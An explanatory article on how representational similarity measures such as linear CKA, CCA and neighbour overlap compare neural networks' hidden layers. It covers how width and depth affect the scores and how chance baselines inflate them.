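# How Width and Depth Affect the Similarity of Neural Networks' Hidden Representations

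## How are the hidden representations of two networks compared?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. A unit computes a single number, its activation, by multiplying each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adding up the results and applying a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights start as random numbers, and training gradually adjusts them, over many examples, towards values that give good outputs. A training run, or seed, is one training of a network from its own random starting weights. Two runs of the same program on the same data end with different weights.

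A layer's width is its number of units, and a network's depth is its number of successive layers. In image networks, most layers are convolutional, meaning each unit is a small filter that slides across the image. Width is then the number of filters, or channels. Many deep networks also have residual connections, through which a layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Transformers, the design behind current language models, use residual connections throughout. The running sum to which each layer adds is called the residual stream, and its dimension is the transformer's width. An architectural family is a set of models that share a design, and usually a training recipe, but differ in size.

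*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines a layer's representation as the table of its activations on a fixed set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. For example, a layer of 64 units and a set of 10,000 images give a table of 10,000 rows and 64 columns. In a convolutional layer, every filter has an activation at every position in the image, and all the activations for one image can be placed in a single row. A representation is called hidden if its layer lies between the network's input and output.

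Testing whether large networks have more similar hidden representations than small ones requires a score for how alike two representations are. Researchers have proposed dozens of such scores. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) notes that popular ones disagree even on whether two networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing which representations it counts as the same.

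### Why not match the units?

The tables can't usefully be compared column by column, because unit 5 in one network has no reason to correspond to unit 5 in another. Reordering the units of a layer, along with the weights leading in and out of them, does not change what the network computes.

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) tested whether each unit in one network has a counterpart in another. It compared four image networks of the same design, trained from different random starts on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their accuracies were nearly equal, from 58.65% to 58.84%. For each layer, the researchers computed the correlation between every unit of one network and every unit of another, then looked for the pairing that made the correlations highest. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1, but the worst had about 0.3, even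 when several units could share a partner. The middle layers matched less well than the first. One reason the researchers suggest is that a network might use six filters to cover the varieties of human faces where another uses five. A strict pairing would then leave the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner, even though the two sets of filters could still span the same space of patterns. This fits their general finding that the networks shared such subspaces but not the individual units that spanned them.

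Matching neurons are even rarer in language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared every pair of neurons across five training runs of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and found that only 1–5% had a counterpart that was consistently active on the same inputs. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found 5.7% for five runs of the smallest GPT-2, three-quarters of the way through training. They counted a neuron as matched if its correlation with its best partner was at least 0.5 higher than its best correlation with a randomly scrambled version of the other layer. A margin of 0.4 raises the share to 11.3%, and a margin of 0.6 cuts it to 2.4%. The exact figure therefore depends partly on how a match is defined, but most neurons have no match at any of these margins.

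Each network's activations can be put in a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The columns of the two tables have no common order, but each row corresponds to the same photograph in both. We can therefore measure which inputs each network places close together and which far apart, then compare the two arrangements. If both networks place two cats close together and a truck far away, their representations of those three pictures are similar, even if they use different units. Neuroscientists had already compared brain areas, and even species, this way.

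### Linear CKA

Linear centered kernel alignment, or linear CKA, is the most common measure in the literature. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for comparing networks. Let X be the table for a layer of network A and Y the table for a layer of network B, both for the same n inputs. The two layers may have different widths.

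The first step is to centre each column by subtracting its mean, so that every unit averages zero over the inputs. Otherwise, a unit with a large constant activation would make all the inputs look alike.

The next step is to compute the input-by-input similarity matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ. The entry of XXᵀ in row i and column j is the dot product of rows i and j of X, which is the sum over units of the product of the two inputs' activations. It is large and positive when both inputs push the same units away from their averages in the same direction, and negative when they push in opposite directions. Both matrices are n × n whatever the widths of the layers, so a narrow network can be compared with a wide one. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write the similarity matrix as a sum with one term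 per unit, so the order of the units does not affect it either.

Finally, take the overlap of the two matrices. Multiply each entry of XXᵀ by the matching entry of YYᵀ and add everything up. The total equals ||YᵀX||², where the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. YᵀX is a much smaller matrix, with one entry for each pairing of a unit in B with a unit in A, so the same number has a second reading: it adds up how strongly every unit of one layer varies together with every unit of the other. Dividing by the sizes of the two similarity matrices gives

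CKA = ||YᵀX||² / (||XᵀX|| · ||YᵀY||).

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes this as the cosine of the angle between the two centred similarity matrices, with each matrix treated as one long vector. The score is 0 when no unit of A is correlated with any unit of B, and 1 when the two matrices are equal up to a constant factor.

Rotating a representation or multiplying all its activations by one constant does not change linear CKA. A rotation replaces the units with new combinations of them in a way that preserves all distances and angles between inputs, so the dot products stay the same. The constant cancels in the division. But stretching the representation along a single direction changes the score.

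### Correlation and neighbours

Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, is an older statistical method with a more generous idea of sameness. It looks for a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's units whose values over the n inputs have the highest possible correlation, ρ₁. Then it looks for the next best pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the sums already found on its own side, and gets ρ₂, and so on until the narrower layer, with p₁ units, has no directions left. The usual score is the average:

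CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ₁) / p₁.

Some papers average the squared correlations instead. Because CCA can use any weighted sums, its result does not change when an invertible linear map is applied to either table. Such a map can rotate, stretch or shear the data, as long as no information is lost. This invariance is arguably desirable, because the next layer also begins by taking weighted sums, so its weights could be adjusted to undo the map and the network would work as before.

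Kornblith and colleagues give two arguments against measures that ignore all invertible linear maps, such as CCA. The first is that stretching a representation affects training, because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Separately trained networks also have similar directions of greatest variation, but CCA gives these no more weight than the faintest ones. The second argument is a theorem that any measure ignoring invertible linear maps gives the same score to every representation with at least as many independent units as there are inputs. An invertible map can turn any of these representations into any other of the same size, so the measure can't distinguish them. This is a problem for a study of width, because wide layers are the most likely to have that many units.

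Two variants try to keep CCA away from the faint directions. Singular vector CCA, or SVCCA, first discards the directions of least variance, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the total, and then applies CCA to what is left. Projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, comes from Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. They had noticed that many of the canonical correlations between a layer and its own final state went on changing long after the network's performance had levelled off, and took these for noise. PWCCA therefore replaces the plain average by a weighted one,

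PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of A's units, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. The correlation ρᵢ gets more weight if hᵢ accounts for more of the activations of A's units. The weights come only from A, so swapping A and B can change the score. They also depend on the individual columns of X, so rotating X changes them but not any ρᵢ.

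Neighbour overlap, or mutual k-NN, drops linear algebra altogether. For each input i, find the k inputs closest to it in A's table, call that set N_A(i), and do the same in B's. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, measured neighbour overlap with k = 10 on about 1,000 inputs. They preferred it to CKA because CKA takes in every pair of inputs, however unrelated, and the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter much. But neighbour overlap records only which inputs are neighbours and, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, does not constrain how far away they are.

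| Measure | Reordering units | Rotation | One factor for all activations | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | no effect | no effect | no effect | changes score |
| CCA | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| SVCCA | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect only if it keeps the same directions |
| PWCCA | no effect | changes score | no effect | changes score |
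| Neighbour overlap | no effect | no effect | no effect | changes score |

"Changes score" means that the score can change, not that it must.

### Four inputs

An example small enough to work out by hand shows how much these measures can differ. Two networks receive the same four inputs. Network A has one unit, with activations (1, 1, −1, −1). Network B has the same unit and a second one with activations (b, −b, b, −b), where b sets how strongly the second unit varies. Each unit's activations average zero, so they don't need centring.

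In A's similarity matrix, inputs 1 and 2 have similarity 1, as do inputs 3 and 4, and every pair across the two groups has similarity −1. In B's matrix, inputs 1 and 2 have similarity 1 − b². When b = 0.5, this is 0.75, so the two inputs are similar in B as well as in A. When b = 2, it is −3, and input 1 is closer to input 3 than to input 2 in B.

For the formula, A's unit has dot product 4 with its copy in B and 0 with the extra unit, so ||YᵀX||² = 16. The two terms below the line are ||XᵀX|| = 4 and ||YᵀY|| = 4√(1 + b⁴). Hence

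CKA = 16 / (4 · 4√(1 + b⁴)) = 1/√(1 + b⁴),

which is 0.97 for b = 0.5, 0.71 for b = 1 and 0.24 for b = 2.

CCA gives 1 each time because B contains an exact copy of the narrower network's only unit, and the correlation between the two copies is 1 however large the extra unit's activations become. PWCCA also gives 1, because there is only one correlation to weight. SVCCA gives 1 until b reaches about 10, when the shared unit accounts for less than 1% of B's variance. The 99% rule then discards that unit, and the score drops to 0. Neighbour overlap with k = 1 is 1 at b = 0.5 and 0 at b = 2 (with a tie at b = 1), as expected from the change in input 1's nearest neighbour.

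So CCA measures whether what A represents is present in B at all, while linear CKA measures whether it is a large part of what B represents. CKA depends heavily on the directions with the most variance. The formula contains a fourth power because the extra unit's variance is b² times that of the shared one, and CKA contains the square of that ratio. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves more generally that disturbing a single principal component of a representation (its principal components are its directions of variation, in order of size) has an effect on CKA that grows with the square of that component's variance. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier expressed the same relation in another form, showing that linear CKA is equivalent to CCA with squared correlations when every pair of directions, one from each network, is weighted by the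 variances of both.

The directions in which activations vary most are not necessarily the ones a network relies on. Suppose we multiply the extra unit's activation in B by four and divide its outgoing weights by four. The network's output stays the same, but b rises from 0.5 to 2 and CKA with A falls from 0.97 to 0.24. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists such unequal scaling and the duplication of units among the things raw linear CKA is sensitive to.

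The opposite error, a high score despite a real loss, occurs in practice. Ding and colleagues took the last layer of BERT, a language model whose layers have 768 units, and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. They measured how many had to be deleted before the layer differed from the original more than it differs between two training runs of BERT. By linear CKA, the answer was 97%, which leaves about 23 components. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the layer to tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. PWCCA crossed its threshold after about 55% of the components were deleted, when accuracy was 75%. But PWCCA did badly on another test. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT runs as further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network, so a change of random seed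 outweighed even large changes in depth. CKA did better on that test. The two measures are prone to different errors, and neither is safe to use without knowing which.

### Matching layers and reading heatmaps

Kornblith and colleagues used a test to choose between the measures. If two networks have the same design and differ only in their random starting weights, then layer 4 of the first, for example, should be more similar to layer 4 of the second than to any other layer of the second. They trained ten small 10-layer image networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and for every layer of every network found the most similar layer in each of the others. They excluded the output layer, leaving nine candidates, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

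Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer in 99.3% of cases. PWCCA did so in 11.1%, no better than guessing, and SVCCA in 15.1% at best. Plain CCA scored 1.4% with averaged correlations and 10.6% with averaged squared correlations. Predicting one layer from the other by linear regression scored 45.4%, better than the CCA-based methods.

This result did much to make CKA the default, and it is strong evidence for convolutional networks of this kind, but it does not carry over to every architecture. An appendix to the same paper applies the test to ten transformers trained to translate English into German, where every measure did far better than chance. The scores depended on where in a layer the activations were taken. PWCCA scored between 87.0% and 96.1% and linear CKA between 73.6% and 95.6%, with PWCCA ahead at three of the four places. The test also assumes that corresponding layers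 should be the most similar, which is plausible for networks with the same architecture but offers little guidance for comparing networks of different shapes.

Researchers usually show the similarities in a heatmap, with the layers of one network along the bottom and the layers of another (or the same one) up the side. The brightness of each cell shows how similar the two layers are. When a network is compared with itself, the diagonal is always 1 because each layer is identical to itself. If similarity falls quickly away from the diagonal, each layer changes the representation a good deal. When two separate networks are compared, a bright diagonal means that corresponding layers have similar representations. The brightness needs more careful interpretation than the pattern, since the linear CKA expected by chance depends on the number of units and inputs.

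A large bright square means that many consecutive layers have nearly the same representation. Kornblith and colleagues saw one when they increased the depth of a plain image network, without residual connections. Accuracy rose from 93.9% at 10 layers to 94.8% at 18, then fell to 93.7% at 34 and 91.3% at 66. In the heatmap of the 66-layer network, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last. To check that this was not an artefact of CKA, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer. The classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

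Some patterns come from a network's architecture. A 62-layer residual network produced a fine grid of light and dark cells because the activations just after each addition to the running sum resemble one another, while those inside the blocks, before the addition, do not. When two networks differ in depth, the bright line need not follow the diagonal cell for cell. In comparisons by Kornblith and colleagues, it ran at a slant from the first layers to the last, as though the deeper network's additional layers had been inserted between those of the shallower one.

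## Do wider networks end up more alike?

Copies of a small image network trained from different random starts have more similar hidden representations when every layer is wider. Morcos and colleagues found this in 2018, and Kornblith and colleagues found it again in 2019 with a different measure. The reason is less clear, because widening a network also tends to make it more accurate and can change how the similarity scores behave.

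### The lottery-ticket experiment

Morcos and colleagues expected wider networks to learn more similar representations because of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin had just proposed. Engineers can often delete most of a trained network's weights, in some cases 90%, with little harm, but a network that is small from the start of training usually ends up worse than one cut down from a large network. According to the hypothesis, this is because a large network contains many sub-networks, each with its own random starting weights, so it is more likely to contain at least one "winning ticket", a sub-network whose starting weights allow it to train well. If so, two large networks should be more likely than two small ones to contain the same winning ticket, and so to learn similar representations.

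To test this, the researchers started with a network of 11 convolutional layers, growing from 64 filters in the first to 512 in each of the last three. They made 13 versions by multiplying the width of every layer by a factor between 0.25 and 7, so the last layer had between 128 and 3,584 filters. They trained five networks of each size on CIFAR-10 and computed the PWCCA distance (1 minus the PWCCA score) between every pair of the same size. The distance fell as the networks became wider.

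A similarity score can change just because the layers have more units. To control for this, the researchers used a random subset of 128 filters from the final layer in every comparison. That is the narrowest network's entire final layer but less than 4% of the widest's. They argued that any remaining bias should work against their finding, because sampling so little of a wide layer makes wide networks look less similar than they are. The fixed sample also keeps the number of units below the number of inputs, as CCA-type measures require. The drawback is that the result covers only the final layer.

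The lottery ticket hypothesis predicts this outcome, but the outcome is weak evidence for the hypothesis. The experiment did not identify any winning sub-networks or show that two networks had the same one. As the researchers noted, the theory of infinitely wide networks also implies that the distance should shrink towards zero.

### The repeat with CKA

PWCCA was a weak basis for the claim because it failed the layer-matching test on convolutional networks. Kornblith and colleagues used linear CKA in their width experiment. They trained ten networks at each width, all with eight convolutional layers and the same number of channels in each layer. They then compared each layer with the corresponding layer of the other networks, using the CIFAR-10 test images.

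CKA approached 1 as width increased, levelling off at smaller widths in early layers than in late ones. A plausible reason is that early layers mostly detect edges and other simple patterns, and fewer channels can cover the useful ones. Morcos and colleagues had seen something similar in another experiment, where the early layers of different networks were about equally similar whether the training labels were correct or random.

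The networks also became more similar to the widest ones as their own width increased, but they were generally more similar to other networks of their own width than to the widest. This suggests that narrow networks have something in common that wide ones lack, in which case width affects which representation the networks approach as well as how closely they approach it. If narrow networks were just noisy copies of the representation that wide networks learn, a narrow network should match a nearly noiseless wide one better than it matches another narrow one, because only one member of the pair would be noisy. For example, if two such copies had independent noise and a CKA of 0.64 with each other, each should have a CKA of about 0.8 with the noiseless version.

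In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion from networks' outputs. They averaged the outputs of many narrow networks, which should cancel the differences due to random starting weights, but the average still performed worse than a single wide network. They call the remaining gap the "bias of narrower width". At small widths, it was much larger than the part of the gap that averaging removed.

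Both of the original width studies used small networks and one small dataset. They compared only corresponding layers, so their scores don't show whether a wide network's fourth layer has become more like another network's fourth layer or more like all of its layers. The pattern also has exceptions, since some layers of very wide residual networks differ a good deal between runs. Another problem is that CKA's chance baseline can rise with width. With the number of inputs fixed at 1,024, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88 between the combined width of two representations and the score they needed to beat chance.

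### Is it width or accuracy?

In their experiment, Morcos and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between PWCCA distance and test accuracy. They computed the distances from training images alone and suggested that such distances might predict a network's test accuracy without held-out data.

But the wide networks were both more accurate and more alike, so the correlation can't show whether either caused the other. Width might make representations similar directly, or it might do so by making networks more accurate, since there are fewer ways to get the answers right than to get them wrong. Training settings could matter too. The same paper describes 200 networks of identical design, trained with various learning rates (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights). Their representations fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate, although all the networks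 had similar training loss. The width experiment apparently used the same learning rate for every network, which may have suited some widths better than others because the best rate usually depends on width.

Holding the width fixed is one way to separate these explanations. Morcos and colleagues did this by training one group of five networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels and another on randomly shuffled labels. Both groups fitted their training data almost perfectly, but only the first could generalise to new images. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more similar to one another than those trained on shuffled labels. So a large difference in similarity can arise without any difference in width, and it can accompany a difference in generalisation.

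It does not always do so. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate samples of data and measured how well an input's nearest neighbours in one network predicted its neighbours in the other. For a simple network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, they derived the agreement exactly. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and let SNR be the signal-to-noise ratio of the data. When α is above 1, the correlation between what the two networks learn is

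ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)).

With α = 2, the formula gives a similarity of 0.83 for an SNR of 5 and 0.5 for an SNR of 1. Yet Umar and Laio report that networks in this regime have the same generalisation error whatever the SNR. When α is below 1, networks trained on cleaner data can be more alike and generalise worse. The formula does not include the hidden layer's width.

The correlation falls to zero as α approaches 1, where the network has just enough freedom to fit its training data exactly. In nonlinear networks, including convolutional ones trained on CIFAR-10, Umar and Laio found that agreement dips near the corresponding point. Widening a network adds parameters, so it could also make similarity fall before it rises. This is a conjecture, because Umar and Laio varied the amount of data, not the width. The networks of Morcos and colleagues were probably too large to show such a dip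 clearly, since even the narrowest had almost half a million weights for 50,000 training images.

Networks can be equally accurate and still have different representations. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), small networks with different training histories reached matching accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but their hidden layers remained different as measured by linear CKA. The difference lasted through 50,000 further training updates.

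In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with only two units in the last hidden layer, so that each image became a point on a plane. Two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a CCA score of only 0.55. In one, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. Cars and trucks were neighbours in all ten runs, as were cats and dogs, but aeroplanes and birds were neighbours in only five. This design probably exaggerates the disagreement, because with ten classes in two dimensions, most classes can't be next to everything they resemble, but it still shows that networks that perform similarly well can have different representations.

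### Newer experiments that vary width

Nielsen and colleagues also ran one of the cleaner tests of width. They sampled points on a plane and divided them into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes by their angle around the centre. Their networks had three fully connected layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units, followed by a representation of two units. They trained 20 networks for each combination and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. As width increased, the distances between the representations became smaller on average and less spread out.

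The result can't come from comparing larger tables, because the layer they compared had two units at every width. The accuracy threshold only partly addresses the other confound. With 6 classes, 16 of the 20 narrowest networks passed, compared with all 20 of the widest. With 18 classes, 10 of the 20 networks passed at width 64 and 19 at width 256. The wide networks that passed may well have been more accurate than the narrow ones that did. The distance is also fairly close to a comparison of outputs, because the researchers first used each network's output weights to turn its two activations into log-odds, which express how much more probability the network assigns to one label than another.

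Vyas and colleagues used more realistic conditions. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-5M, a collection of 5 million small images, without repeating any image. They used the maximal update parameterisation, which adjusts the scale of the weights and the learning rates to the width, so that even extremely wide networks keep learning new features and the best training settings hardly change. This makes it less of a concern to use a single learning rate for all widths. The wider a network was, the higher its CKA with the widest one.

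In the same setting, networks with about 128 channels or more had nearly identical loss throughout training. If similarity continues to rise among networks that wide, better performance is very unlikely to be the reason. Harder tasks required wider networks for consistent loss, with about 512 channels for ImageNet and about 4,000 units for a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. When Vyas and colleagues trained repeatedly on a smaller set of 200,000 images, the training loss still differed between widths, even at the largest widths they tried. The earlier CIFAR-10 experiments also reused their data many times, so the two kinds of experiment may have different explanations.

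These results make it unlikely that the width effect is only a by-product of accuracy or of larger tables. But none of the experiments compares narrow and wide networks of exactly equal accuracy, which would be the most direct test.

### The same features in fewer units

Narrow networks might also score low because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern of activation across many units. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of fur. Two narrow layers might therefore contain the same features but score low because the patterns differ.

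Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out what this does to linear CKA. Suppose that two layers of m units both represent the same n features, with m smaller than n. The activations are y = Az, where z lists the strengths of the features and A is the matrix that packs them into the units. The dot product between inputs i and j is then zᵢᵀAᵀAzⱼ. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, CKA depends only on how similar AᵀA is in the two networks. If each network's packing is random and independent of the other's, the expected score is roughly

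CKA ≈ m / (m + n).

For 1,000 features, that gives a similarity score of 0.09 with 100 units and 0.33 with 500, although the two layers represent exactly the same features. In simulations, pairs of layers that shared only some features could even score higher than pairs that shared all of them, if the latter had fewer units.

So CKA could rise with width without any change in which features the networks learn. But the formula assumes completely unrelated packings, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for networks trained in similar ways. The formula also predicts a CKA of no more than about 0.5 when there are fewer units than features. The scores near 1 that Kornblith and colleagues found in their widest networks would therefore require either more units than features or similar packings.

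*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) shows in small models that the features can also change with width. Pairs of networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons learned to represent 64 known features from different random starts. Wider pairs had more features in common because each network had room for more, but the two networks still arranged those features differently across their neurons. In this case, the low similarity between narrow networks came partly from representing different features and partly from arranging the shared ones differently.

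However, networks with more units can be less consistent in which individual units they learn. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to break another model's activations down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of the features in a dictionary of 512 had a match in a second training run, compared with 87.0% for a dictionary of 4,096 and 54.5% for one of 32,768, although the largest dictionary also allowed twice as many features to be active at once.

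## Can the measure itself make larger networks look alike?

Superposition can give narrow layers a low score even when they share all their features. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* finds that greater width and depth, by contrast, can inflate scores. Linear CKA between unrelated layers rises with their width, so wide layers can score high even when they share no features. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which tends to raise the score when researchers report only the best pair. Large models tend to be both wider and deeper than small ones, so their raw scores can rise with size even if the models have no more in common.

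### Chance similarity between wide layers

Suppose X and Y are tables with n rows and d columns. We draw every entry independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the tables are unrelated. Their CKA is ||YᵀX||² / (||XᵀX|| · ||YᵀY||), and we can estimate each part by counting.

The matrix YᵀX has d² entries. Each is the dot product of a column of Y with a column of X, which is a sum of n random products. These sums are negative as often as positive, but their squares are never negative and average n. The numerator adds up all d² squares, so it is about d²n.

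The matrix XᵀX also has d² entries. Those off the diagonal compare different columns and again have an average square of n, for a total of roughly d²n. The d entries on the diagonal are dot products of columns with themselves. Each is about n, so their squares add about dn². The sum is dn(n + d), and the norm ||XᵀX|| is its square root. YᵀY has a norm of the same size, so the bottom of the fraction is about dn(n + d). Hence

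CKA ≈ d²n / (dn(n + d)) = d / (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, this chance baseline is 0.11 for layers of 128 units, 0.50 for 1,024 units and 0.89 for 8,192 units. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes a nearly identical approximation that also covers layers of different widths. By this approximation, the baseline for two layers is the geometric mean of the baselines each would have with a layer of its own width. For layers of 128 and 8,192 units, it is about 0.31.

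In the input-by-input similarity matrices, an input's dot product with itself is about d, while its dot product with another input is typically only about √d in size. As d grows, the diagonal entries of both matrices become large and nearly equal, and the other entries become small by comparison. Two such matrices match regardless of what the networks have learned, and most of the score comes from each input's similarity to itself.

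The same thing happens when the layers do have something in common. Suppose their CKA would be c if we could use unlimited inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves, for Gaussian tables with a shared signal, that the measured score still approaches 1 as d grows and n stays fixed. Counting as before gives

CKA ≈ c + (1 − c) · d / (n + d).

A true similarity of 0.25 would therefore appear as 0.33, 0.63 and 0.92 at the three widths above. An experiment that tested every width on the same 1,024 inputs would show similarity rising steeply with width even if the true similarity stayed constant. Using more inputs reduces this error. With 100,000 inputs, the baseline for 1,024 units falls to 0.01.

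### Effective dimension

Trained activations are not independent random numbers. Many units are correlated, and a few directions often hold most of the variance, which lowers the baseline. The exact size of this effect comes from an older literature, because linear CKA is the same quantity as the RV coefficient, which statisticians have used since the 1970s. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, give its average over all the ways of shuffling the rows of one table:

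average CKA = √(β_X · β_Y) / (n − 1), with β = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

Here the λᵢ are the variances of a table along its principal components, and β acts as an effective dimension. It is 1 if all the variance lies along a single direction, and equals the number of units if the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

If the first principal component of an 8,192-unit layer holds 90% of the variance, the layer's effective dimension is at most 1/0.9², or 1.23. With 1,024 inputs, two such layers have a chance baseline of about 0.001, whereas the Gaussian formula gives 0.89. Extra units therefore raise the baseline only if they add directions with appreciable variance. This apparently happens in some pretrained image models, where the score needed to beat chance rose with width.

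Murphy and colleagues show that plain CKA can mislead on real data. They compared the layers of two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same photographs. For magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields outside the head, plain CKA was just as high after they shuffled which recording belonged to which photograph. A version of CKA corrected for chance was about zero both before and after shuffling. For functional MRI, the corrected score was slightly positive before shuffling and zero after, so some of that similarity was real.

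### Why CCA fails sooner

CCA gives weak directions as much weight as strong ones, so its chance level depends on the number of independent units, and a low effective dimension does not reduce it. If we fit n random numbers, one for each input, with a weighted sum of d unrelated units, the best fit explains about d/(n − 1) of their variance by chance. The average squared canonical correlation between two unrelated layers is the same, where d is the width of the wider layer. With 1,024 inputs and 512 units, it is about 0.5.

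Once there are as many independent units as inputs, the fit is perfect for any set of numbers. For example, three independent units and three inputs give three equations in three unknown weights, which have a solution whatever the target values. Theorem 1 of Kornblith and colleagues, about measures that ignore invertible linear maps, holds for the same reason. To prove it, let X and Z be tables with n independent rows and p columns, where p is at least n. Adding p − n rows to X, independent of each other and of the existing ones, gives a square, invertible matrix X′, and doing the same to Z gives Z′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Z′ is invertible, and XA = Z. Such a measure therefore can't distinguish X from Z, even if one is a trained layer and the other is random noise.

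Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has images, so comparing them with CCA would require more data than training them did.

In simulations with unrelated tables, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that PWCCA rose nearly to its maximum when d reached n and stayed there. Mean CCA peaked near the same point and then fell roughly as n/d. This fall is expected if the average includes all d correlations, because at most n − 1 of them can be nonzero. SVCCA hardly changed with width because it first reduces each table to a few directions.

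Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline, which does not depend on width. If two representations of the same n inputs are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the other. The expected overlap is therefore also k/(n − 1).

| Units per layer | Linear CKA | Average squared CCA | Neighbour overlap, k = 10 |
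|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.01 |

Unrelated Gaussian tables get these scores by chance with 1,024 inputs. The CCA column averages only the correlations that can differ from zero.

### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they commonly compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. With more pairs, the highest score is likely to be higher by chance alone.

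*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* derives a limit on this inflation. Let M be the number of layer pairs, and suppose that the chance scores of each pair have mean μ and exceed it by t or more with a probability of at most exp(−t²/2σ²), as they would for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability that at least one of the M pairs does so is at most M times as large, M · exp(−t²/2σ²). That product is above 1 until t reaches σ√(2 log M), so it rules nothing out before then, but beyond that point it shrinks quickly. The expected maximum therefore can't be much more than σ√(2 log M) above the mean. For two or more pairs, the final bound is

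E[highest score] ≤ μ + 3σ√(log M).

The derivation holds even if the pairs aren't independent. Neighbouring layers of a network usually resemble each other, so the actual inflation is smaller than it would be for M independent draws.

The factor √(2 log M) grows slowly with the number of pairs, M. Two 2-layer models have 4 pairs and two 128-layer models have 16,384, but the factor rises only from 1.7 to 4.4. How much this matters depends on σ. If scores run from 0 to 1, the general argument guarantees only that σ is at most 0.5, which is too loose to be informative. For independent Gaussian tables, the spread of CKA is roughly 1/(n + d), so with 1,024 inputs even a search through thousands of pairs should add less than 0.01. The width effect is far larger in that setting. The search could add more for real layers, because they differ in effective dimension and the maximum will tend to come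 from pairs with high baselines.

### Leaving out the diagonal

Since the chance overlap comes almost entirely from the diagonals of the two similarity matrices, one remedy is to leave them out. Let K and L be XXᵀ and YYᵀ with their diagonal entries set to zero. The unbiased estimator of the overlap is

[ tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀKL1 / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3)),

where 1 stands for a column of n ones. The term tr(KL) is the overlap of the remaining entries. The other two terms do the work of centring without bringing the diagonals back. Unbiased CKA uses this estimator for the overlap of X with Y and for the overlap of each table with itself, then divides as usual. Unrelated layers get a score of about 0, which can be slightly negative.

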